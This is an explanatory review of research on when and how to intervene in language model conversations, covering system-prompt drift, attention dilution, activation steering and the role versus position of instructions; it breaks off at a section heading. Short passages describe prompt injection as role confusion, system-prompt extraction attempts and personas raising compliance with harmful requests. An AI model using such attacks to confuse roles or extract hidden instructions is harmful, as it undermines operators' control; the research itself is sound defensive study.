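# Timing and content of interventions in conversations with language models

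## What an intervention in a conversation is

An intervention is a deliberate change that developers or researchers make during a conversation to alter how a language model behaves. Retraining the model would be too slow and costly for this. Instead, they can add text to the conversation, usually an instruction. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also edit the numbers it computes as it predicts each small piece of text, which researchers call activation steering.

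Suppose a developer builds a maths tutor on a language model and wants short answers, but by turn 9 the tutor's replies have grown to a page each. (A turn is one message. Here the user writes the odd turns and the model writes the even ones.) A correction is easy to write: "Solve concisely. Avoid repeating calculations or explanations." The developer could put it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the first message, or insert it as a reminder just before the model writes turn 10. The developer could also leave the text alone and add a vector to the model's internal state to make its answers shorter.

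The wording comes from *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), which compared that system prompt with a steering vector on a small reasoning model. On 997 school-maths questions that the model could already solve, the prompt shortened its output by 37.0% and the vector by 42.9%, and each lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. So text and a vector can aim at the same change and have effects of similar size, at least on single questions.

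The effect of an intervention may depend more on its timing or more on its content. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) frames the question in similar terms, as one of when to intervene and what to inject. Timing might account for most of the effect, since an instruction can come too early or too late to do any good, but a fair test of that hypothesis has to vary one of the two while holding the other fixed.

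### What the model reads at each step

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. The context is everything available to it when it writes the next token: the system prompt, every turn so far, and whatever it has already written of the current reply. By default, only this text carries over from one reply to the next. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, explains that a program normally sends the full history with every request, though a beta feature can keep it on the server for a short while. The guide adds that Claude need not have written the earlier replies in that history. A developer can therefore rewrite any earlier part of a conversation between turns.

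Nearly all current models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. Each layer passes a long list of numbers for each token to the next layer, and *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this representation the residual stream. The list for one token at one layer is an activation, written h. In the small model that Vitenko steered, h has 2,048 numbers. Each layer adds to h the output of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a small network that works on that token alone.

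Attention is the part that matters most for timing. For the token in progress, the layer computes a query q. Every token in the context has a key k and a value u. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the result o for one attention unit as a weighted average:

a_j = exp(q · k_j / √d)

o = (Σ_j a_j u_j) / (Σ_j a_j)

Here j runs over the tokens in the context and d is the length of a key. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value enters the average. The weights sum to 1, so weight on any other token in the conversation leaves less for an instruction.

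A token attends only to itself and to tokens before it, so its keys and values do not change once the model has computed them. The model stores them in the key-value cache, which spares it from recomputing the whole sequence at each step (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, 2025). For each new token, the model forms new queries and compares them with all the stored keys. In that sense, a transformer rereads the whole conversation every time it writes a token. The system prompt is as available at turn 40 as at turn 2, but its influence can fade. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the share of fluent replies that followed a system prompt fell from 91% to 71% over 20 rounds of question and answer.

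Some recent models work differently. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) uses Qwen3.5 models, which alternate ordinary attention with linear attention. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a separate entry for every token.

### The steering formula

The basic form of activation steering is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

*Angular Steering* (2025) describes two popular operations for editing an activation h. One adds a direction to h, and the other removes a direction from it. The edited activation is written h′.

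The vector v is the steering direction, which determines what the edit pushes the model toward. Researchers usually build it by subtraction. Vitenko, for example, built one direction from 297 correct solutions by taking the average activation just before an ordinary paragraph and subtracting the average just before a paragraph that opens with "Wait", where the model is about to check its work. Adding this vector makes the model more likely to continue without checking.

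The number α is the strength. Its scale differs between papers, so their values are hard to compare. Vitenko multiplies α by the length of h, so at α = 1 the added vector is as long as the activation, while others use a fixed size. If α is too large, the model stops working properly. At α = 2, the largest model in Vitenko's experiments ran to its token limit in 39% of attempts at competition problems.

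Two further choices do not appear in the formula. One is the layer. An edit at a given layer changes what all the layers above it compute for that token, and leaves the layers below untouched. Vitenko edits about 70% of the way up, and in a 36-layer model found layers 22 to 30 about equally good and layer 18 too weak. The other is the set of token positions: the last token of the user's message, every token of the reply, or some selection. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, write this choice into the formula with a switch m that is 1 or 0 at each token t:

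h′_t = h_t + m_t αv

In this version m carries the timing, α the strength and v the content, and a researcher can change any of them alone.

A model can attend to a sentence in its context and draw something different from it for each new query, whereas a steering vector adds the same thing whatever the question. Jumle tested the effect of this difference by telling two small models facts about a user, such as the name of a dog, and then asking for replies that needed them. The models used the fact properly in 96–98% of replies when it was in the context, but in at most 15% when it was stored as a vector. At higher vector strengths, they mostly repeated the name in a loop. A vector is much better suited to a broad instruction such as "be brief". Still, replacing the tutor's reminder with a vector probably changes the content of the intervention as well as the method.

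### Timing, content and strength

Timing covers five separate choices, and all of them apply to text and to steering alike.

| Aspect of timing | A reminder to the tutor | A steering vector in the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Goes in at turn 2 or at turn 10 | Switches on at turn 2 or at turn 10 |
| Duration | Stays for one reply or for the rest of the conversation | Acts for one token, one reply or all later replies |
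| Recurrence | Appears once or every few turns | Acts at every token or only at paragraph breaks |
| Trigger | Follows a fixed schedule, or waits for an overlong answer | Follows a fixed schedule, or waits for a signal in the activations |
| Position in the context | Sits at the top or right before the next reply | Edits the tokens of the user's message or those of the reply |

Vitenko varied only when steering began, keeping its direction and strength fixed. Steering from the first paragraph break shortened the output by 48.6%, while starting after 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens shortened it by 51.5%, 46.9% and 44.2%, respectively. Strength mattered far more. In a follow-up on a larger set of questions, lowering the strength α from 1 to 0.25 reduced the shortening from 48.8% to 24.0%. The starting point may still matter in other settings. Unsteered answers averaged 3,856 tokens, so even the latest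 start left most of a typical answer to steer, and the test covered single answers rather than conversations.

In an experiment by Leins and colleagues, the trigger and recurrence of interventions varied while their duration stayed the same. They had models play a student with ADHD for 28 turns and sent corrective messages along the way. In some conditions, they sent the messages after turns 8, 16 and 24 regardless of what the model was doing. In others, they sent a message only when ratings of the student's behaviour had moved far enough from their level at turn 4. This trigger also changed the recurrence, because it could produce anywhere from zero to five messages. In all conditions, each message stayed in the context for one reply only.

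When an intervention starts is separate from its position in the history. A developer who decides at turn 10 that the tutor should be brief can still put the instruction at the very top, because the program resends the whole history each turn. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes both editing the system prompt and appending a new system message at the end of the history. The same instruction, added at the same moment, can go in either position. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes how a request can resume from a stored beginning of the conversation, but the match has to be exact, so an edit at the top forces the model to process everything after it again. Position also matters when instructions conflict, because Claude models give later system messages precedence over earlier ones.

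The content of an intervention is what it pushes the model toward. One can read the content of a text intervention, but has to measure that of a vector because the label on its direction may be wrong. Jumle stored the sentence "I can't stand jazz music" as a vector by subtracting the model's average state on parallel sentences about other genres, such as rock and classical music. Vectors made this way for dislikes pushed later recommendations toward the thing the user disliked. When the subtracted state came from the opposite sentence, about being a huge jazz fan, the vector pushed recommendations away from it.

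Strength needs its own place because it can stand in for timing. Eshraghi and colleagues found that the best strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls. Zhu and Zhu derive a rate of exchange for a single attention unit. Adding a vector with strength λ at a whole set of tokens has nearly the same effect there as adding it at one token j with strength

β = λ × (sum of a_i over the steered tokens i) / a_j

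provided the vector does little to change how much attention those tokens receive. If 128 steered tokens all drew equal attention, one token would need 128 times the strength to match them. This is a statement about one step of attention and does not settle which strength gives the best behaviour. It does mean that a comparison of brief with continuous steering at equal α is partly a comparison of weak with strong. The two settings can also work together: *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) describes a gate that decides when to steer and a controller that decides how much as complementary parts. Text has no such dial. A developer can make a reminder longer, blunter or more frequent, but each of those alters its content or its recurrence.

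Late interventions also come after more text. The tutor's reminder at turn 10 follows nine turns, including four long-winded replies that serve as examples of how this tutor answers. At turn 2, the same reminder would not have to compete with those examples. If it works less well at turn 10, the cause may be the accumulated text rather than the timing itself. A late reminder also has fewer turns left to affect, so adding up its effects over the whole conversation favours the early one.

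### How an effect can outlast the intervention

Persistence is the part of an effect that remains after the intervention has stopped. There are three routes for it.

The most obvious way an intervention can keep having an effect is through text left in the context. If the tutor's reminder stays in the history, the model attends to it at turn 20 just as it did at turn 10, and it is debatable whether the intervention has stopped at all. Developers can prevent this by removing the text. Leins and colleagues did so after each reply, and Anthropic offers system messages that reach the model for only one turn.

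Steering adds no text to the conversation, but it can leave altered keys and values in the cache. When a developer changes a token's activation at one layer, the layers above it compute different keys and values for that token, and the model stores them. Every later token then attends to them, even after the developer has switched the steering off. Belitsky and colleagues' method works only through the cache. They edit the stored keys and values once, before the model writes its first token.

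How much the edits affect later tokens this way varies. Vitenko took 789 answers that the model had written under steering and ran each through the model twice, once with the edits and once without. The text was identical in both runs, so altered wording could not explain any difference. Excluding the tokens right after a steered paragraph break, 99.1% of the token probabilities changed by less than 20%, and the median did not change. The edits were made only at paragraph breaks, which were a few per cent of the tokens, so the result may not hold for steering at every token. Edited states are also lost if the developer's program discards the cache and rebuilds it from the text without steering.

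The model's own altered replies survive even that. Zhu and Zhu steered a single token, the last one of a request for instructions to make a synthetic opioid. The model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse, with no further edits. The edited state may have kept the refusal going, or the word "Sorry" may have been enough, since a refusal usually follows it. Zhu and Zhu's experiments do not separate these two explanations. In the tutor's case, the same thing could happen without any steering. If a reminder produces one short answer at turn 10, that answer stays in the history as an example for turn 12, after the reminder is gone.

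## Why a system prompt loses influence as a conversation grows

Developers usually write a system prompt once and expect it to hold for the whole conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by having two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds of a message and a reply. To test one copy at a given round, they replaced the other copy's message with a fixed question and scored the new answer with a short program. For the system prompt "Always reply in French", the question was what to do in London as a tourist, and the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

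Across 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, a model from 2023, the tested copy gradually stopped following its system prompt. It also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it knew only through the partner's messages. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 followed its own prompt more consistently, but its adherence still fell by about 10%.

When two chatbots talk to each other, drift might come from the pairing rather than the length of the conversation. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Persistent Personas?* and avoid the problem by fixing the user's messages in advance. They gave seven models the personas of fictional characters, such as HAL 9000, and ran each dialogue for more than 100 rounds. The personas still faded, and they faded faster when the user wanted practical help than when the user interviewed the character. On a personality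 questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the character's and towards those the same model gives with no persona. All the dialogues fitted inside the models' context windows, so no model had lost its system prompt. The fading also had a benefit, because models with personas initially complied with more harmful requests than models without them, and that gap shrank as the dialogues went on.

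Newer models drift too. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a rule in the first message, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and tested them over 50 rounds. Accuracy in following the rule fell by 26% on average between the first round and the last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the 11, lost at most 12%. However, *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift levels off.

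### Attention and the split-softmax repair

Li and colleagues suspected that a system prompt loses influence because it receives less of the model's attention. They added up the attention weights on all the tokens of the system prompt and called the total π. In one attention head of LLaMA2-7B, π stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next one. To explain the drop, they proved that in a simplified transformer, the text a model writes stays within a narrow region of activation space around the text it started from. A user's messages can bring in tokens from outside that region, and these compete with the system prompt for attention.

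This is a neat account of the steps and plateaus, but the measurements behind it cover a single head in a small model over 12 conversations. They also show only that attention and obedience fall together, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. One way to test for a causal link is to push attention back up and see whether obedience returns. Their method for this, split-softmax, replaces π with

π′ = π^k

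where k is between 0 and 1, and a smaller k gives a stronger correction. The method then rescales the weights on all the other tokens so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 2% becomes 14%, and a share of 0.2% becomes 4.5%. The first share has grown sevenfold and the second 22-fold, so the correction strengthens by itself as the system prompt fades.

They compared split-softmax with two other methods. One repeats the system prompt before the user's messages as a reminder. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three methods lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so a fair comparison has to hold that loss equal. On that basis, split-softmax did as well as the others or better. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round, but its effect then faded.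 Split-softmax was stronger than repetition early in the conversation but weaker late. The comparison used only five system prompts, in 20 pairings.

Other researchers have since increased attention to instructions in different ways. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) adds a constant B to the score of each instruction token, which multiplies its weight relative to other tokens by e^B. *HIPO* (2026) trains the model to comply with system prompts without changing how attention is computed. After this training, the model attends more to the distant system prompt and less to the user's nearby message when it starts a reply. Ordinary chat training seems to have a similar effect. Li and colleagues found that the chat version of LLaMA2-7B gave its system prompt a larger share of attention than the base version did, although the share still declined.

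### Why the share falls as 1/t

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, works out how fast the share should fall. The simplest case is uniform attention, in which every token gets the same weight. If a system prompt has P tokens and t more tokens follow it, then

share of the system prompt = P / (P + t)

Once t is much larger than P, this is roughly P/t. A 200-token system prompt is 20% of a 1,000-token context, 2% of a 10,000-token context and 0.2% of a 100,000-token context.

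Real attention favours some tokens over others, and the theorem allows for this. It applies to transformers that normalise activations before each attention step, as most current ones do. Normalisation keeps every attention score between some limits −B and B, so no token can have more than e^(2B) times the weight of another. That gives

share of the system prompt ≤ e^(2B) × P / (P + t)

A model can therefore favour its system prompt by a large factor, but the factor is fixed while t keeps growing.

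The prompt can also act indirectly. A token just after the prompt absorbs something from it, and later tokens read that token. Xiang calls this relay. To bound both effects together, imagine running the model on two different prompts followed by exactly the same text, and let δ(t) be the distance between the two final activations at token t of that text. For a model with L layers,

δ(t) ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

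where C depends only on the model. Relay contributes the logarithm, which slows the fading but cannot stop it. The name comes from physics, where a black hole keeps almost no trace of the matter that formed it. The theorem is conditional because it holds the later text fixed.

The theorem also assumes that activations never come close to zero just before normalisation, which Xiang checked on sample texts but did not prove. It does not cover attention limited to a sliding window of recent tokens, or linear attention, which the Qwen3.5 models in Jumle's experiments use in some of their layers.

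The bound is far too loose to predict anything at the conversation lengths people use. In a trained model with 160 million parameters, the highest and lowest scores in the early layers typically differed by 17 or 18, so some tokens had over ten million times the weight of others. The bound would start to constrain the weight of a 200-token system prompt only after billions of tokens.

In trained models of 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the trace of the prompt in the activations beyond the first few layers shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the length of the text and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, the trace falls to a quarter when the text grows tenfold, whereas pure dilution (α = 1) would reduce it to a tenth. But these prompts were mostly single sentences, and the text after them came from Wikipedia. The exponent measures how quickly a sentence fades from the activations,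 and a model might stop obeying an instruction sooner or later than that.

### Cancelling the dilution

Xiang then tested the cause directly, by raising the attention score of the prompt's tokens by

s × log((P + t) / P)

Adding log x to a score multiplies the token's weight by x before the weights are rescaled, so at s = 1 the boost offsets the growth of the context under uniform attention. As a placebo, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch of text right after the prompt. The table shows the results for the 160-million-parameter model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so higher values are worse.

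| Boost | α in layer 6 | α in layer 11 | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | – |
| Prompt, s = 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.48 | +2.6% |
| Placebo, s = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| Prompt, s = 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 | +16.1% |
| Placebo, s = 1 | 0.34 | 0.53 | +10.3% |

Boosting the prompt slowed the fading much more than boosting its neighbours. The placebo probably helped a little because the tokens after the prompt carry some information from it. Tuning the boost separately for each attention head stopped the fading and even reversed it, but raised perplexity by at least 140%, which means the network no longer worked normally. Still, these results are better evidence that dilution causes fading than the parallel decline that Li and colleagues observed.

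The boost also changed behaviour. With the system prompt "answer only in French", a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters stayed in French for 2,048 tokens in 31% of samples, and in 94% with the boost at s = 0.5. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the boost raised the share from 84% to between 94% and 100%. As a side effect, the share of the larger model's outputs whose second half discussed the instruction itself rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

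The part of Xiang's study most useful on timing is a small eight-round test in which a user writing in English kept asking the larger model for the next chapter of a story. Xiang compared the logarithmic boost, which grows as the conversation gets longer, with a constant boost of the same average size. Without any boost, 78% of conversations stayed in French throughout. At the lower of two strengths, both boosts raised this to 84%. At the higher strength, the growing boost reached 91% and the constant one 88%. With only 32 conversations per condition, these differences could easily be chance. Still, the growing boost should have had a clear lead if what mattered most was helping when the prompt is weakest, and it did not.

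### Why a small share can be enough

The 0.2% share assumes that the model treats the system prompt like any other text. For a 200-token system prompt to keep 20% of the attention in a 100,000-token context, each of its tokens needs about 125 times the weight of an ordinary token. That takes a score only 4.8 higher, because ln 125 ≈ 4.8. Trained models can produce much larger differences, given the spreads of 17 or 18 that Xiang measured. Whether a model gives the system prompt this extra weight depends on its training.

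Attention heads also differ in what they attend to, so an average over all of them can hide the few that matter. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) describes a test in which a model answered questions from 20 documents, only one of them relevant. Without any boost to attention, the model got 59% exactly right. Using split-softmax to raise attention to the relevant document in selected heads improved this score, but a strong boost across 600 heads made the answers worse than no boost.

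A token contributes its attention weight times its value, so a high weight does not guarantee much influence. For example, trained models often put a lot of weight on the first token, even though its value carries little information. Researchers call this an attention sink. In fully trained models, Xiang found that attention to the prompt poorly predicted how fast the prompt's trace faded. This is a problem for explanations of drift based only on attention weights.

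Finally, a prompt can keep influencing a model through the text the model has already written. When Xiang let models write freely for 512 tokens, a simple classifier could no longer identify the prompt's details, phrasing or genre from the latest text. It could still identify the prompt's language with 81% to 84% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A French prompt leads to a French opening, which makes more French likely. The maths tutor's short answers can outlast a reminder in the same way.

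### A separate route for the system prompt

If dilution occurs because the system prompt shares attention with the whole conversation, a model could be given separate attention for the system prompt alone. *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (Li, 2026, not the Li of the 2024 study) does this by inserting extra blocks between the layers of an existing model. In these blocks, every token of the conversation can send queries, but only the system prompt supplies keys and values, so the weights on the system prompt add up to 1 at any conversation length. The blocks have no effect at first, and training on 50,000 general examples adjusts them while the original model stays frozen. The ordinary attention layers continue to work as before.

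Li tried ten placements in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. No placement was best on every test, but a few blocks spread over the later layers gave a good balance, so Li used that design in Llama-3.1-8B. The control was an adapter of the same size, in the same layers and trained on the same data, but without the special route.

| Test of the 8B model | Original model | Control adapter | Separate route |
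|---|---|---|---|
| Following a system prompt over several turns (SysBench) | 60.8% | 42.3% | 58.6% |
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 71.2% | 61.7% | 69.1% |
| The same, with 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of essays added | 41.4% | 31.8% | 33.9% |
| Giving in to a prompt full of bad examples (lower is better) | 10.0% | 38.1% | 25.0% |

The separate route clearly beats the control on three of the four tests, but it does not beat the original model on any of them. Most likely, the training data did some harm and the route prevented much of it. The test in the third row comes closest to measuring dilution, since it buries a system-prompt instruction under a long text. The route gained only two points over the control on that test. If dilution were the whole problem, an undiluted copy of the instruction should have helped more. However, Li trained each version only once, and better training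 data might produce a larger benefit.

### Conversations in which nothing faded

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, found no forgetting in long conversations, though they had expected it. They began each conversation with 12 facts or rules, such as a project's codename or an order never to reveal a secret key. In every round, they then added 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text and asked the model to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the 12 items. GPT-4o still had all 12 right when they stopped after 142 rounds, as did a DeepSeek model after 200. When the user claimed that the codename had changed, GPT-4o pointed out the original and asked for clarification.

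Better models cannot be the main reason, because a study that found a steep decline also tested GPT-4o. In *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Myung (2026) told models to answer in at most five sentences and then asked a question that invites a long answer. GPT-4o complied 96% of the time when the rule and the question came in one message, but only 63% of the time when the conversation included 5 to 15 turns of unrelated talk. The choice of model does matter to some extent, since compliance fell only from 96% to 89% for Gemini-2.5-Flash but from 93% to 24% for GPT-4o-mini.

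The task matters more. Myung also had the models work out the final date, time and party size of a restaurant booking after the user had wandered off topic or changed their mind. GPT-4o fell from 100% to 86% on this task, less than half its drop on the length rule. Attention is well suited to recalling facts, because a question about a codename gives the model a query that matches the codename's key. A question about the Byzantine Empire doesn't resemble a rule about sentence counts, but the rule still has to shape the whole answer.

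*Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) measures recall of constraints separately from adherence to them within the same conversations. Researchers gave models a brief with hard constraints, developed an idea with them over several turns, and asked them at the end to restate the brief. The restatements were 97.3% accurate, but many of the ideas broke constraints that the models restated correctly, so a memory test alone would have missed these failures.

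Ma and Liu's method of measuring retention probably helped too. GPT-4o often repeated the key facts word for word in its summaries, which put a fresh copy into the context at every round. By round 142, the model could read the codename from its previous reply without needing the original message. The test of the rules was also easy, because nobody tried to talk the models into breaking them. The result is good evidence that models can retain facts through long, noisy chats, but weak evidence that they will keep up a style or a persona.

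### What dilution leaves unexplained

Canaverde and colleagues also ran conversations in which a new rule replaced the old one every five or ten rounds. Each time, accuracy returned to about its first-round level, even at round 41. This should not happen under uniform attention, because a ten-word rule has the same small share of a long context whether it arrived at the start or a moment ago. The decline after each replacement was also often steeper than the first decline. Under the 1/t law it should be shallower, because a conversation grows about tenfold between rounds 1 and 10 but only by about a fifth between rounds 41 and 50, so a late rule should lose little of its share.

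One possible reason is that a late rule, like the tutor's late reminder, competes with the replies already in the history. By round 41, the history contains 40 replies, all written under other rules. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) study this conflict by giving a model an instruction and then inserting prewritten replies, attributed to the model, that follow a different pattern. This competition would also explain why Li and colleagues' chatbots picked up their partners' instructions.

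*DIAL* (2026) presents a steering method that pushes the model towards a concept at every token, so later text cannot crowd out the push as it can a prompt. The effect still weakened, and the method's overall score was 0.75 by the tenth round. A version trained on long contexts stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, so some of the fading may come from training on short, single exchanges.

Drift can also start before there is much text to dilute the system prompt. In Myung's dialogues, compliance with the five-sentence rule was already down to 40% at five turns, and it did not fall steadily after that. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* looked at conversations in which the user pressed for changes and the model drifted. By its count of turns, the first violation came by turn 2 in 72% of them and by turn 3 in 95%. In nearly all of these conversations, a reminder scheduled for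 turn 8 would have come too late to prevent the first violation, though it might still have corrected the drift.

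## Where an instruction is placed

A developer could put the maths tutor's rule about short answers in the system prompt or, with the same wording, at the top of the user's first message. Chat formats mark each message with a role, such as system, user or assistant, and developers train many models to rank system messages above user messages. Moving the rule therefore changes its role as well as its position. This makes the hypothesis about timing harder to test, because a change in the model's answers could come from the new role rather than the new position.

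### The same rules in a different message

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay that followed up to 160 rules, such as a required first word, an exact number of paragraphs, and words to use or avoid. The rules went either in the system prompt or in the user's message, just before the request for the essay. No essay met all 160 rules, so the table compares the share of rules that each model followed. For comparison, it also shows the effect of writing the rules in markdown instead of plain text.

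| Model, with 160 rules | User's message instead of system prompt | Markdown instead of plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 points | +2.1 points |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 points | −4.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no clear difference | +1.2 points |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 points | −0.7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 points | −0.8 points |

Two models did better with the rules in the user's message and two did worse. The loss for Qwen 27B may be due to chance, because the error margins are too narrow: they were calculated as if the 160 rules in one essay were separate tests. Placement mattered more than markdown for four of the models, though only slightly more for Qwen 35B.

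The format of the rules could matter more than their placement. With 80 rules, the share that Gemini followed was 10.7 points lower when the rules were in prose than in plain text, and 15.0 points lower when they were in a table. Many of the failed answers contained no essay, only a leftover fragment of the model checking the rules. The other four models stayed within about 2.5 points of their plain-text results.

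The rules were placed either in the system prompt or in the user's message with an empty system prompt. They came before the task in both cases, so their position hardly changed, and the differences in the middle column are mostly due to the role of the message that contained them.

Role made a much bigger difference for models that converse in speech. *Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025) tested instructions to speak in a certain way throughout a conversation, such as sadly, quickly or with an Indian English accent. In their first reply, most models followed the instruction far less often when it was in the system message than in the user's message. For sad speech, the drop was about 50 points for GPT-4o mini, 30 for GPT-4o and 20 for Step-Audio 2 mini. For an Indian accent, GPT-4o mini dropped by nearly 80 points. Instructions about speed had almost no effect when placed in the system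 message. Perhaps these models learned to change their voice mainly from users' requests, but their developers have not published enough about the training data to check.

Putting the instruction in the user's message worked better at first, but the style still faded. Told to sound sad, GPT-4o mini did so in 85% of its first replies and 9% of its fourth. It could still restate the instruction every time Lin and colleagues asked, and having it do so before each later reply reduced the average drop from 65 to 30 points.

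### Why position and role are easily confused

In ordinary training data, the system message always comes first. A model that learns to obey text with a system marker will therefore behave the same on this data as one that learns to obey whatever comes first. The two models behave differently only when something unusual appears at the start.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested which of the two a model learns. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on examples in which the system prompt set a task and the user's text looked like a request of its own. When the task was to sort questions into fact, opinion and hypothetical, the right reply to "What if humans could live forever?" was "Hypothetical". They also added examples with the system and user texts swapped, so the model could not simply learn which kinds of task to obey.

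The fine-tuned model seemed to have learned the roles. In one test, the system prompt told the model to say whether the user's text contained a password, and the user's text was written to make it output a different word. The model did its assigned task every time. But when a few general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the task in the system prompt, its success rate fell below 50%. In a related test, adding such sentences after the task did much less harm.

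The added sentences have a meaning of their own, which might have distracted the model, so Wang and colleagues also tried padding the start with blank tokens. In another test they changed only the position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's place in the input. Both changes had the same effect as the added sentences. The further the task was from the start, the less the model treated it as an instruction, even though it was still inside the system message.

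They suspect that position is the easier cue. Models learn to mark the first tokens of a text during their original training, as attention sinks show, but encounter few role markers until much later. During fine-tuning, they therefore left a gap of 256 or 512 in the position IDs between the system and user texts, so that each token's ID indicates which text it belongs to. In one comparison, the model resisted 62% of attempts to extract the system prompt, up from 33%. On another test, its success rate fell from 90% to 85%. Performance on ordinary requests was about the same as after normal fine-tuning.

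These models had been fine-tuned for the experiment, but there is similar evidence from the activations of a model tested as released. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict a token's role from the activations of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The training texts were identical apart from their role markers, so the classifier could learn only how the markers affect the activations. Ye and colleagues call the probability the classifier assigns to the system role "Systemness".

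They then removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted the model's usual system prompt, correctly marked, at token 100. The prompt's Systemness was about 5%. Unmarked user or chatbot text at the beginning scored close to 100%. Even when the system prompt came first, Systemness fell quickly with position.

The model may still follow text with a low Systemness reading. On 160 prompts in which a system instruction contradicted a user instruction, Systemness relative to the equivalent score for the user role predicted which one the model followed moderately well. It scored 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. Many of the cases must therefore depend on something other than this internal measure.

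### Moving position and role separately

Measuring the two effects separately requires moving text both within a message and between messages. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) placed a short note of wrong advice at the end of the system message, at the top of the user's message, or after the answer options. The questions were multiple-choice, and Qwen3.5-27B almost always answered them correctly without the note. Moving the note from the system message to the top of the user's message changes its role but leaves it just before the question, while moving it from there to after the answer options changes its position but keeps its role.

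Changing only the role made a difference of 3 to 6 points, and the note did slightly less harm in the system message. Changing only the position made a much larger difference, but which position was most harmful depended on what the note said. A bare claim such as "The answer is B" did the most harm after the options, where the model answered wrongly 21.7% of the time, compared with 10.9% when the claim was in the system message. With a persuasive but false argument attached, the note did the most harm before the question, where the error rate was 67.2%, compared with 40.4% after the options. Ni repeated the experiment with an independently written prompt and found the same reversal.

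So for this model, the best position depends on the content. Content also had large effects when the position was fixed. When placed after the options, a hedged claim from "another participant" produced 6.6% errors, while a confident claim from "the session organiser" produced 49.9%. These claims are advice rather than instructions, though, and the results come from one model on one benchmark.

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave actual instructions to 14 open-weight models, most of which they ran both with and without a reasoning step. Each task came with instructions that could not be followed together, such as one to write the field names in a data file in camelCase and another to write them in kebab-case. A program recorded which instruction the model followed. The percentages below exclude replies that followed none of them.

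Models followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. Coming first is therefore an advantage within a message, but often not across a conversation. Studies that put all their conflicting instructions into one prompt could easily miss this difference.

In the next comparison, the operator's policy came first, in the system message (the developer message for gpt-oss), and a conflicting line came later, from the user, a tool or a saved note. Qwen 3 models followed the policy in 6% to 17% of these conflicts, and Qwen 3.5 models in 12% to 42%. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank the system and developer roles above the user, and they followed the policy more often, in 63% of conflicts for gpt-oss-20b and 76% for gpt-oss-120b. However, gpt-oss-20b often took no action,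 and its figure falls to 35% if those replies are counted.

Laddha and colleagues then kept the policy at the start but sent it as a user message labelled as coming from the operator. For tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the labelled user message beat the real system message in every model, by 6 to 49 points. The chat formats put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so the policy sat beside them when it was in the system message and after them when it was in the user message. The result therefore does not show that the system role itself weakens instructions. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, the system message did not have this disadvantage.

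Sending the policy last instead of first raised its success rate by 20 to 48 points in Qwen 3 models, though in most of them it still lost most conflicts. In gpt-oss, the gain was 12 to 20 points. Role clearly mattered there too, since the policy in last place won about 88% of its conflicts as a developer message but 54% to 63% as a labelled user message. This seems inconsistent with the 5% Systemness that Ye and colleagues measured by applying a classifier to gpt-oss-20b's activations. They tested the system role rather than the developer role, which may explain some of the gap. Still, gpt-oss-20b evidently responds to a role marker late in the context, despite its low Systemness.

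Nearly all of these instructions were single lines, and each one directly conflicted with another instruction. The tutor's rule about short answers usually conflicts only with a history of long replies, so these percentages do not predict how well the rule would work in either place.

### A reserved place for lasting instructions

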